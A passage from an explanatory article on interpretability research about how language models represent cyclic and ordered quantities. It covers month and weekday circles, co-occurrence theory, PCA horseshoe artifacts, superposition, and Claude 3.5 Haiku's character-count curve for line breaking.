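They then used the circles from plain addition to change the answers to calendar questions. Setting the sum to 6, for instance, should make the model answer "June" to any months question. On average, this shifted probability to the intended answers, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. It largely failed on some questions, such as which month is three months after January. Goodfire acknowledges the enlargement in its summary and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

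The evidence from individual neurons does not depend on such an enlargement. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, whose outputs point most strongly into the subspace for the sum. Each fires periodically as the sum increases and writes to the circle with the same period. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers switched off either these neurons or all the others in the layer. The calendar questions cover durations up to one full cycle.

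| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The same few neurons therefore account for most of layer 18's contribution to all four tasks. The model still does much better than guessing when these neurons are switched off, so it must have some other way to reach an answer.

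### Weaker parts of the base-ten account

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the calendar circles directly, using the method of Engels and colleagues. On the token for the starting month, they found a circle throughout the layers. On the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. The absence of a circle before then is weaker evidence than the copied sums, because the method searches only the five leading principal components. Engels and colleagues had found that ordinary PCA missed the circle of answers in Mistral until they subtracted the effects of the inputs.

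The model's mistakes suggest addition, but they are ambiguous. With durations of up to 24 months, Llama-3.1-8B was right every time the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of the time when it was higher. If the model rotated around a circle, crossing the end of the year should be no harder. However, in the earlier study, Llama 3 8B answered 77 of the 78 questions that cross the new year correctly. That study used a different prompt, durations of up to 12 months, and a score that compared only valid month names. When Feucht and colleagues reworded their own months question, accuracy within one cycle fell from 81 per cent to 51 per cent for one version and 19 per cent for another, so the wording may cause some of the errors on questions that cross the new year.

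The weekday results are also less tidy than the month results. Months have an obvious numbering, but the model does not seem to count Monday as 1. The researchers had to treat Monday as 5 to make the copying experiments fit. They got the most consistent results in the experiments with enlarged circles by treating Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They call this "messy" and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. Switching off the 28 neurons still damaged the weekday answers, so the model does use them for weekdays, but the evidence for particular sums is better for months.

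### How both findings can be true

The two studies intervened at different points in the calculation. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month on its own token, mostly before the model had copied it to the last token. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model combines the starting day or month with the duration. Suppose the model is asked for the month six months after August, and an intervention moves August to October's position on the month circle. A model that rotates would start from a different angle, and a model that adds would start from 10 instead of 8. Both would change their answer from February to April, so the experiment by Engels and colleagues could not distinguish between them.

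Several of the earlier claims therefore still hold. The circles exist in the raw activations, the dictionary's features recover them, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can identify the starting day or month from the circle alone. Replacing the rest of the activation with an average barely changed the effect of the swap, so the position in the plane must give the later layers enough information.

The suggestion that models calculate by rotating around the calendar holds up less well, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. It remains open for Mistral 7B, which Feucht and colleagues did not test, and they caution against assuming that their mechanism exists in other models. A similar mechanism seems likely in Llama 3 8B, an earlier release from the same family as Llama-3.1-8B, but neither study shows it. Feucht and colleagues also do not explain how Llama-3.1-8B turns 14 back into February.

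A shape can contain information without determining how the model processes it. The neurons of a layer can act like a lookup table, turning each month's position into a number. This would work even if the twelve points were in a scrambled order, as long as they were far enough apart. The calendar order could come from the text, where neighbouring months occur in similar contexts, and play no role in the calculation. Llama does seem to calculate with circles, but their periods come from the decimal system.

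### Orderly structure without a use

Other researchers have found orderly patterns that a model hardly uses. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which an event runs from one month to another, and asked when an equally long period starting in a third month would end. If the event runs from January to March and the new period starts in May, the answer is July.

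Arora and colleagues varied the three months independently and used averages to separate the last token's activation into parts, such as the part that depends on a particular pair of months after removing what each month contributes alone. All three pairs gave orderly patterns, arranged by the number of months between the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the part for the pair that defines the event's length caused a large drop in accuracy around layers 15 to 17, but removing the part for either of the other pairs barely changed the results. From about layer 18, the model relied instead on a part that depends on all three months and is arranged by the answer. Feucht and colleagues found the addition in the same layer, although Arora and colleagues sorted the answers by month and so did not test for a sum such as 14.

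The weekday circle may not represent time continuously. Engels and colleagues suggested that it might, after finding that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activation slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size.

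They then tested whether the model uses these shifts, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and reversing the change made it 1.8 hours earlier. The model's representation of the time of day therefore affects its predictions, but the model does not represent the time as a position between two weekdays.

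Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. In an early layer, small movements near a day had little effect on the output, while movements between days had a much larger effect. They caution that researchers do not yet fully understand what causes such stable regions. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to quantities that vary continuously.

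## How word co-occurrence produces circles and arcs

Neighbouring months tend to occur near each other in text, and this may be enough to arrange the months in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) proves that the months form a circle if how often two of them occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle. The proof applies to word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and give each word a single fixed vector. For concepts with a beginning and an end, such as the years of history, the same mathematics predicts an open arc.

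### From word counts to waves

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. Karkada and colleagues measured these on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight, and scored each pair by

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Two words score 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. For most pairs, the score is close to the pointwise mutual information, which is 1.1 (using natural logarithms) for words that occur together three times as often as expected by chance.

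Some of the same researchers had shown earlier that training word2vec, an embedding method, is nearly the same as looking for vectors whose dot products match these scores. When the number of dimensions is limited, the best solution uses the leading eigenvectors of the matrix M. Each eigenvector has one entry per word, and a word's coordinate along the corresponding component is its entry times the square root of the eigenvalue.

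Now suppose that the score of two months depends only on the interval d between them, so that it can be written C(d). In Wikipedia, this is close to the truth. Take a wave around the year, cos(θi), where i is the number of the month and θ = 2πk/12 for some whole number k. The months d places before and after month i have the same score with it, and their values on the wave add up to

cos(θ(i + d)) + cos(θ(i − d)) = 2cos(θd)·cos(θi)

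The right-hand side is the original wave at month i times a number that does not depend on i. Multiplying the wave by the matrix therefore only rescales it, so the wave is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is the sum of C(d)cos(θd) over all twelve months. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and plotting the cosine against the sine for k = 1 gives a circle with the months in calendar order.

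The waves with k = 2 go up and down twice a year. In Wikipedia, the scores fall off roughly exponentially with the interval, so for many evenly spaced words, each k = 2 wave has at least a quarter of the variance of a k = 1 wave. Adding one of them as a third dimension lifts two opposite parts of the circle and lowers the two parts in between, so the months lie on a saddle, like the surface of a Pringles crisp. This third component follows from the same smooth scores as the circle, though someone who saw it alone might call it a feature for solstices and equinoxes.

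### Four seasons on a ring and on a line

Four seasons are enough to work through the calculation by hand. Let each season have a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with its opposite:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the one above it shifted by one place. The constant vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2, because every row adds up to 2. The vectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which are the cosine and sine for one cycle a year, both have eigenvalue 1. The alternating vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.

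Centring the data for PCA removes the constant vector and leaves the cosine and sine. After scaling, these place the seasons evenly around a circle of radius 0.71.

Setting the score between winter and autumn to 0, with the other scores unchanged, turns the ring into a line that starts at winter and ends at autumn. After centring, the eigenvalues are 1.31, 0.75 and 0.19. The table shows the seasons' positions on the first two components for both the ring and the line.

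| | On the ring | On the line |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | (0.71, 0) | (0.69, 0.43) |
| Spring | (0, 0.71) | (0.43, −0.43) |
| Summer | (−0.71, 0) | (−0.43, −0.43) |
| Autumn | (0, −0.71) | (−0.69, 0.43) |

On the line, the seasons form a U because the scores stop falling after two steps. The squared distance between two seasons in the full space is 2 minus twice their score, so winter is a distance of 1 from spring and 1.41 from both summer and autumn. If the points lay on a straight line, summer would be twice as far from winter as spring is, and autumn three times as far, so the points have to curve to fit the actual distances.

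Karkada and colleagues solved the case of a long line along which scores fall exponentially with distance, and compared the result with embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020. The years formed an open curve, as predicted, with smaller ripples in the later components. The curve had kinks around the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles are about those years that the years do not follow the same pattern as others.

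A linear readout can recover the year from an embedding because the embedding's components are waves, and enough waves added in the right proportions approximate a straight line. A successful readout is therefore not evidence that the embedding has a separate direction for "later".

### Horseshoes and phantom waves

Statisticians knew about these arcs long before language models. Ecologists find them when they compare the species at sites along a slope, and psychologists call them the Guttman effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) works out the mathematics for votes in the US House of Representatives.

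"Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods" analyzes 669 votes by 401 members of the U.S. House of Representatives in 2005. The paper measures the distance between two members by how often they disagreed. Because these distances are most meaningful for members who vote alike, it replaces each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which compresses large distances. It then applies multidimensional scaling, a method related to PCA that starts from distances. In the resulting map, the members form two horseshoes, one for each party.

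In their model, the members of a party are evenly spaced on a line from left to right. The first component is approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)), where x is a member's position between 0 and 1, and the second is approximately cos(6.39(x − ½)) minus a constant. The first rises along nearly the whole line, while the second rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The order of members along the horseshoe is meaningful, and in the actual data it mostly agreed with outside ratings of how liberal each member was. The bend comes from the compressed distances and does not represent a second political dimension.

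Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem with signals that vary over time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which shows that PCA produces waves from smooth signals, or from copies of one signal shifted in time, even if nothing in the data oscillates. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the shifted case. If every neuron produces the same bump z(t), but neuron i does so slightly earlier or later by τᵢ, its response is approximately

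aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where aᵢ is the neuron's strength and z′ is the slope of the bump. PCA finds one component shaped like the bump and another shaped like its slope, which goes up and then down. There is only one signal, but the plot suggests two. Even a random walk in a high-dimensional space gives smooth curves of this kind.

Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components. A smooth curve in a PCA plot of features is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Comparing the features with random directions is too easy a test, because the similarities between random directions have no smooth structure. A better null model would have items whose similarity falls off with distance along a line.

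### Telling a circle from an arc

The most direct check is to measure the distance between the two ends in the full space. On the ring of seasons, winter and autumn are 1 apart, as close as any other neighbours. On the line, they are 1.41 apart, as far apart as any two seasons that are not neighbours. For the months, the test is whether December is as close to January as it is to November.

A closed ring also gives pairs of equal eigenvalues, because a cosine and a sine with the same number of cycles fit it equally well, while an open line does not. The first two eigenvalues were 1.31 and 0.75 in the season example and about 0.07 and 0.02 in the model of the House. In real data, the pairs on a ring are only approximately equal. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month calculation on 17 million words of Wikipedia and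 found two approximate pairs. The median step between neighbouring months was 31 degrees in the plane of the first pair and 66 degrees in the plane of the second, compared with 30 and 60 degrees for a perfect ring.

Persistent homology, a method from topology, turns the gap check into a general test for loops. It links points within a certain distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. If the points form a ring, a loop appears once neighbours are linked and lasts until links cross the middle. On the season ring, the loop lasts from a distance of 1 to 1.41. On the line, the ends link at the same distance as the points across the middle, so no loop lasts.

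By these standards, the circle of months in word embeddings is real. PCA produces the waves, but the months also form a closed loop in the full space, because December and January occur together about as often as other neighbouring months.

### Removing the co-occurrences between months

The months' co-occurrence with other words is enough to produce the circle. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together no more often than chance, and kept all the other scores in the Wikipedia matrix. In the resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the removed scores.

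The proposed explanation is that the use of many other words also depends on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". "December" and "January" are therefore similar partly because they occur near the same words, even if they never occur together.

To test this explanation, the team built much smaller matrices from the twelve months and a few helper words, again without any scores between months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. As the team added more seasonal words, the reconstruction error fell roughly with the square root of their number. Adding random words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

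The circle is robust when many words follow the seasons, because the eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to their number. Removing the scores between months changes only 144 entries of the matrix, each between −2 and 2, which can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, this shift is too small to disrupt the circle.

The limited number of dimensions also matters. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words reproduces every score exactly, including the zeros between months. An embedding with fewer dimensions has to rely on patterns that many words share, such as the yearly cycle.

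The test shows that the order of the months is present in the text many times over, since it can still be recovered from the other words. Filtering out sentences that mention two months would probably not prevent a model from learning the order. The test does not show that the circle can arise without this information in the text.

### How well the theory fits language models

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with activations from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. In the leading components of the activations, months formed the predicted circle and years formed an open curve. For the US states, they also found components that vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts.

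The shapes resemble each other, but the proof covers only word embeddings, and the team ran the removal test on those too, not on a language model trained on altered text. They cite other studies in which language models learn which words occur together before more complex patterns. This makes it plausible that the early geometry survives, but the theory does not explain how a transformer's later layers preserve or change it.

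Some of the differences come from tokenization. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the model's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more similar than the theory predicts. For the states, the leading component mainly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

The position of "May" depends on context. In word embeddings, it lies off the circle because it is also a verb, and the researchers excluded it when they computed the components. In the language model, "May" on its own was also out of place in every layer. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, the distortion faded through the layers, which a theory with one vector per word cannot describe.

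The theory also gets the absolute size of the shapes wrong, even for word embeddings. Its simple version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia matrix about half are negative. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves still appear right.

A prompt can also impose a ring that the training text does not contain, and whose order the statistics of that text therefore cannot directly supply. *Context Is King* (2026) examines such rings in eight language models, using persistent homology and a measure of how closely the similarities between activations match those expected of the ring. Models with a closer match were better at identifying adjacent items after one example, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The paper acknowledges that larger models may simply do better on both measures.

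According to the theory, calendar circles would appear even in a model that never did calendar arithmetic. The theory predicts positions for the seven weekdays or twelve months but nothing about the space between them, which fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that the weekdays behave like separate states.

### Chords and stars

Moving every month forward by one place leaves the scores nearly unchanged. Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry, and a complete set of symmetries forms a group. Storan and colleagues extended the theory from calendar shifts to symmetry groups in general. The words' coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations, which are its simplest building blocks. For calendar shifts, these are sines and cosines.

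They tested a richer group of symmetries on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One kind of symmetry moves all the chords up or down by the same interval, and another exchanges major and minor chords. If the scores had these symmetries exactly, many scores would be equal. Replacing each set of scores that should be equal with its average kept 82 per cent of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords kept nearly as much.

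The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones. Each circle follows the circle of fifths from music theory, so C and G are neighbours even though they are seven semitones apart on a keyboard. The order around a ring therefore depends on which items occur together, and need not follow the most obvious numbering, such as counting by semitones.

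The third case is the night sky. Other researchers had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when prompted about which are close together. If the score of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere, with the slowest first. The three slowest give the sphere itself. Storan and colleagues found this sequence in five of seven models, including Mistral Large 2.

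The researchers also looked for the sphere in text. Ordinary Wikipedia text showed no relation between co-occurrence and distance in the sky, probably because it mostly uses the objects' names in other senses. From 24 astronomy books, they selected the four whose co-occurrences best tracked distance in the sky, which total 131,000 words. Embeddings from these books put the objects roughly in their true positions, with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the language model.

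The result is less impressive because the selection favours books in which a sphere is likely to appear. Storan and colleagues estimate from simulations that matching the language model's accuracy would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind. A large model has plausibly been trained on that much, but this does not show that it learned the sphere from co-occurrence. Storan and colleagues also note that most families of words may have no such symmetry, and that applying the theory to language models rests on an empirical assumption.

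### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the months, starting from the theory of superposition. Their model is an autoencoder that compresses words into a space with fewer dimensions than there are words. It represents how a network might store concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them.

Each input represents a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, one for each word in the vocabulary. A one means that the word appears somewhere in the block, and the order of the words is lost. The network gives every word i a direction wᵢ in a space of m dimensions and reconstructs its value fᵢ as

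f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum over all other words j is the interference. In the toy models by Elhage and colleagues, interference was mostly noise, but in real text it can carry information. "Christmas" is more likely to appear when "December" does, so an overlap between their directions pushes the reconstruction toward the correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

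Arranging the months in a ring also reduces false positives. When a passage lists all twelve months, their vectors point in every direction around the ring, so their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The ReLU and a negative offset bᵢ suppress much of what remains.

Words related to the Beatles show how much a network can rely on context. In ordinary text, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames. But when the input contained only one of these words, the network could hardly reconstruct it. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction for 81 per cent of the passages with "Beatles".

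A network uses this strategy most when it has few dimensions or when training penalises large weights. Treating interference as noise requires each word's direction to have a length close to one, so the total squared length of the weights is about 10,000 for 10,000 words. Projecting the words onto the m leading principal components requires a total of only m. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection.

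In the experiments, words of the same kind, such as names or sports terms, formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. These clusters appeared on UMAP plots, which do not show how much the directions changed, so a smaller experiment provides better evidence. It used twelve artificial concepts whose correlations formed a ring. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and all perpendicular to one another when it had twelve.

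The months behaved similarly. With 1,000 dimensions, their directions formed a circle in calendar order. In wider networks they became perpendicular, while the Roman numerals from I to X still had an ordered structure. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, an embedding with a dimension for every word keeps the circle as long as the scores between months are intact. The results differ because word embeddings are trained to reproduce the similarity of the months at any size, while an autoencoder is trained only to reproduce its input. With enough dimensions, it can do that without any overlap between directions. The statistics of text therefore do not guarantee a circle in every model.

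### Circles that a task requires

Some circles appear even though nothing in the data is correlated. Networks trained on modular addition, which is addition around a clock face, arrange the numbers in circles although every pair of numbers occurs equally often. To explain these circles, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something such as the word "cat" is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity, such as an angle or a latitude, that a linear readout can recover.

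Features that code for presence would be expected to form a circle only if the things they stand for are correlated and the network has limited space to represent them. Features that code for values form a circle whenever the values themselves trace one. For example, if a network represents the sine and cosine of an angle to use in a calculation, plotting the two against each other gives a circle.

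Experiments on modular addition and a map task showed this. In the map task, a small network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to output the direction from one to the other, such as north-west. Each pair appeared only once, so no city occurred especially often with its neighbours. The network still learned coordinates. A linear readout trained on some of the cities explained 98 per cent of the variance in the positions of the others.

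They then removed parts of the representation. The table shows the accuracy on each task when they kept only the dimensions for coordinates or angles, which discarded more than 90 per cent of the space, and when they removed only those dimensions.

| | Map directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98% | 100% |
| Only the value dimensions kept | 93% | 94% |
| Only the value dimensions removed | 22% | 3% |

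Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches which inputs occur together. If it doesn't, as in these two tasks, the network probably built the shape for the task. A match is harder to interpret. For example, mentions of months in text follow a yearly rhythm, and a language model also has to answer questions about dates, so the text may have produced a circle that the model then learned to use. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two causes in realistic models to future work.

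## A curve that counts the characters in a line of text

Months appear in text as words, so a model can learn their order from which words occur near each other. But no token gives the number of characters since the last line break, so a model that needs this number has to compute it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced this computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the count lies on a curve, and that some attention heads compare this curve with a second one for the line width.

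### The task

Lines in emails, source code and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the current line. In the study's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the correct prediction is a line break. The model has to infer the limit from earlier lines because it isn't stated in the text.

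For a larger test set, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Ten features and one curve

The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million features and averaged each feature's strength at every character count. Ten features had smooth profiles that changed strongly with the count. One fires from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from roughly 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strength gives a finer estimate than either alone. Features that fire at higher counts cover wider ranges.

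The curve also appears in the raw activations, without the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a helix-like curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. Dictionaries of three sizes produced features with very similar ranges, although some features split further by line width.

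A linear readout predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. As with the years of history, this does not mean that the model represents the count along a single direction.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be the simplest way to represent 150 counts, but it would have to be long. If neighboring counts such as 42 and 43 must be a distance δ apart to be distinguishable despite noise, then 1 and 150 must be 149δ apart. Activations for high counts would be very long vectors, and the model repeatedly rescales its activations, which would squeeze those counts together. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve this but take 150 dimensions.

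Bending the curve is a compromise. Suppose the counts are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, each with an angle θ. Adding waves that go round two and three times as fast, and shrinking the result back to length 1, gives each count six coordinates:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

For close neighbours, the three waves multiply the squared distance on the circle by 1, 4 and 9. The average is 14/3, so neighbours are about 2.2 times as far apart as on the circle, although no vector has become longer.

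A drawback is some unwanted similarity between distant counts. The cosine between two counts θ apart is now (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ)/3. It falls to −0.44 at 75 degrees, rises to about zero at 120 degrees, and later falls again. Haiku's curve has a similar pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing: as counts get further apart, their cosine becomes negative and then positive again.

To derive the ringing, the researchers started with the similarities one would want, high between neighbours and zero otherwise, and computed the best approximation in five dimensions. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. Both methods gave rippled curves. Rippling is therefore an efficient way to separate neighbouring values, but this may not be why Haiku's curve has ripples, since smooth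 similarities in text produce the same kind of waves in word embeddings.

### Building the count

An attention head lets one token collect information from earlier ones. If x is the activation on the current token and y the activation on an earlier one, the head computes the score

(Qx)·(Ky)

where Q and K are learned matrices. It then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one.

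Five attention heads in the first layer make an initial estimate of the character count. At the start of a line, each head puts all its attention on the preceding line break. After some tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens instead. One head switches after about four tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while this head attends to the line break, it writes an estimate of about 16 characters. Once it no longer attends to the break, it writes a higher estimate because the line so far must be longer. It also adjusts for tokens longer or shorter than average.

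The heads switch at different points in the line of text. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but their sum is curved. Together, the five heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues focused on attention because it affected the count four times as much as the layers' neurons did.

### Comparing the count with the width

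Line-break tokens have their own family of features, which represent the length of the line that just ended. To compute how much room is left on the current line, the model has to compare this length with the current character count.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a readout direction for every character count and every line width. In the raw activations, the directions for a count and a width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, but even then their cosine was only about 0.25. The researchers then multiplied the directions by the Q and K matrices of what they call a boundary head. The cosine rose to almost 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. The same matrices work for every width because they shift the whole curve along itself. A random head in the same layer showed almost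 no such pattern.

This comparison would not work if each number had only one dimension, because the score would be a product that keeps growing with the count instead of peaking as the count approaches the width.

A single boundary head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Other heads shift the curve by different amounts, so each is most sensitive in a different range. For example, one varies most between 5 and 15 remaining characters, and another between 10 and 20. The summed outputs of three heads trace a curve in two dimensions on which the values are evenly spaced.

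Late in the model, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91 per cent of the time it ranks a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't. In the "aluminum" example, the most influential feature fires only when the next word is too long to fit. Its main inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" as the next word and a feature for being near the end of the line. This most influential feature raises the probability of a line break and lowers the probability of "aluminum".

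### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's leading components from one early layer. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers also changed the count in the "aluminum" example from 42 to other values by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

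Gurnee and colleagues show the sizes of these effects in graphs. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, which measured how many characters too early the model breaks a line. At a line width of 150, removing the three leading components of the count raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect.

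Swapping one count for another, like swapping weekdays, does not show that later layers need the points to be in order. The weights of the boundary heads are better evidence for the curve's shape, because one matrix can shift every count by the same amount only if the points are suitably arranged. For the weekdays, nobody has identified a comparable step that needs the calendar circle.

### Inputs that mislead the count

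The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to find inputs that disrupt it. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of changes to computer code they attend to "@@", which can mark a sensible place to start counting. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the line break and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted a line break correctly.

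They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Without an insertion, the probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs changed it moderately and left the line break as the top prediction. A few disrupted it substantially, and most of those, such as ">>" and "}}", looked like code or delimiters. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to change the prediction more. This is only a correlation, but no one could have got the idea of testing "@@" from a picture of the curve.

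"@@" also affected the model's answers to questions about which of two pieces of text was shorter, so the counting heads probably do more than predict line breaks.

### What features and curves each leave out

The ten features and the curve describe nearly the same activations, but they are useful for different things. The features came first. Gurnee and colleagues had tried to study the task without them, but made little progress because they had not separated the count from the width or expected to find the width only on line-break tokens. The dictionary supplied candidate variables that no one had to name in advance. It also covers the choice of the word "aluminum", for which the researchers had no curve.

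Describing the comparison through features, however, produces a long list of connections, such as one between "35 to 50 characters so far" and "the previous line had 40 to 60". The researchers call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". Describing it through the curve replaces the list with a single shift. The curve also explains why several boundary heads are necessary, and the researchers correctly predicted the others after finding the first.

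The geometric description requires knowing and measuring the variable, which is easy for characters and much harder for most concepts. The features were also hard to interpret, and dozens seemed to be vaguely about line breaks until the researchers tested them on text of known widths. Neither the geometric description nor the feature description explains how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles uncertainty and words made of several tokens.

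### Other models and other counts

Line breaking is a narrow task that Haiku does well, and Haiku's weights are not public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open models. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8 per cent for the smaller Pythia-410M and 77.9 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. A linear readout of the count was also weaker in GPT-2, with a best R² of 0.36, compared with 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B. The ability therefore doesn't depend on size alone, and T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more.

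The stronger models had smooth curves, and public dictionaries for Llama and Gemma contained features that peak at particular counts. But three components accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in Llama, so its curve is simpler than Haiku's. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so its results show only that the count is present in them.

"Helix" may also be too strong a word for the shape. In Llama, the curve took about 155 characters to make one turn, and the lines of text were at most 150 characters long. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn, and the share of variance that an ideal helix explained fell from 69 to 18 per cent.

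They also tested how much the shape matters by fine-tuning Llama to move its internal count toward various targets. Only the training in the second row of the table used the model's predictions. The errors are averages over widths of up to 300 characters.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
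| The count as a plain number | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |

The helix was the best of the internal targets, but a plain number did nearly as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from a clearer count rather than the helical shape. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so fine-tuning must also have changed something outside those coordinates.

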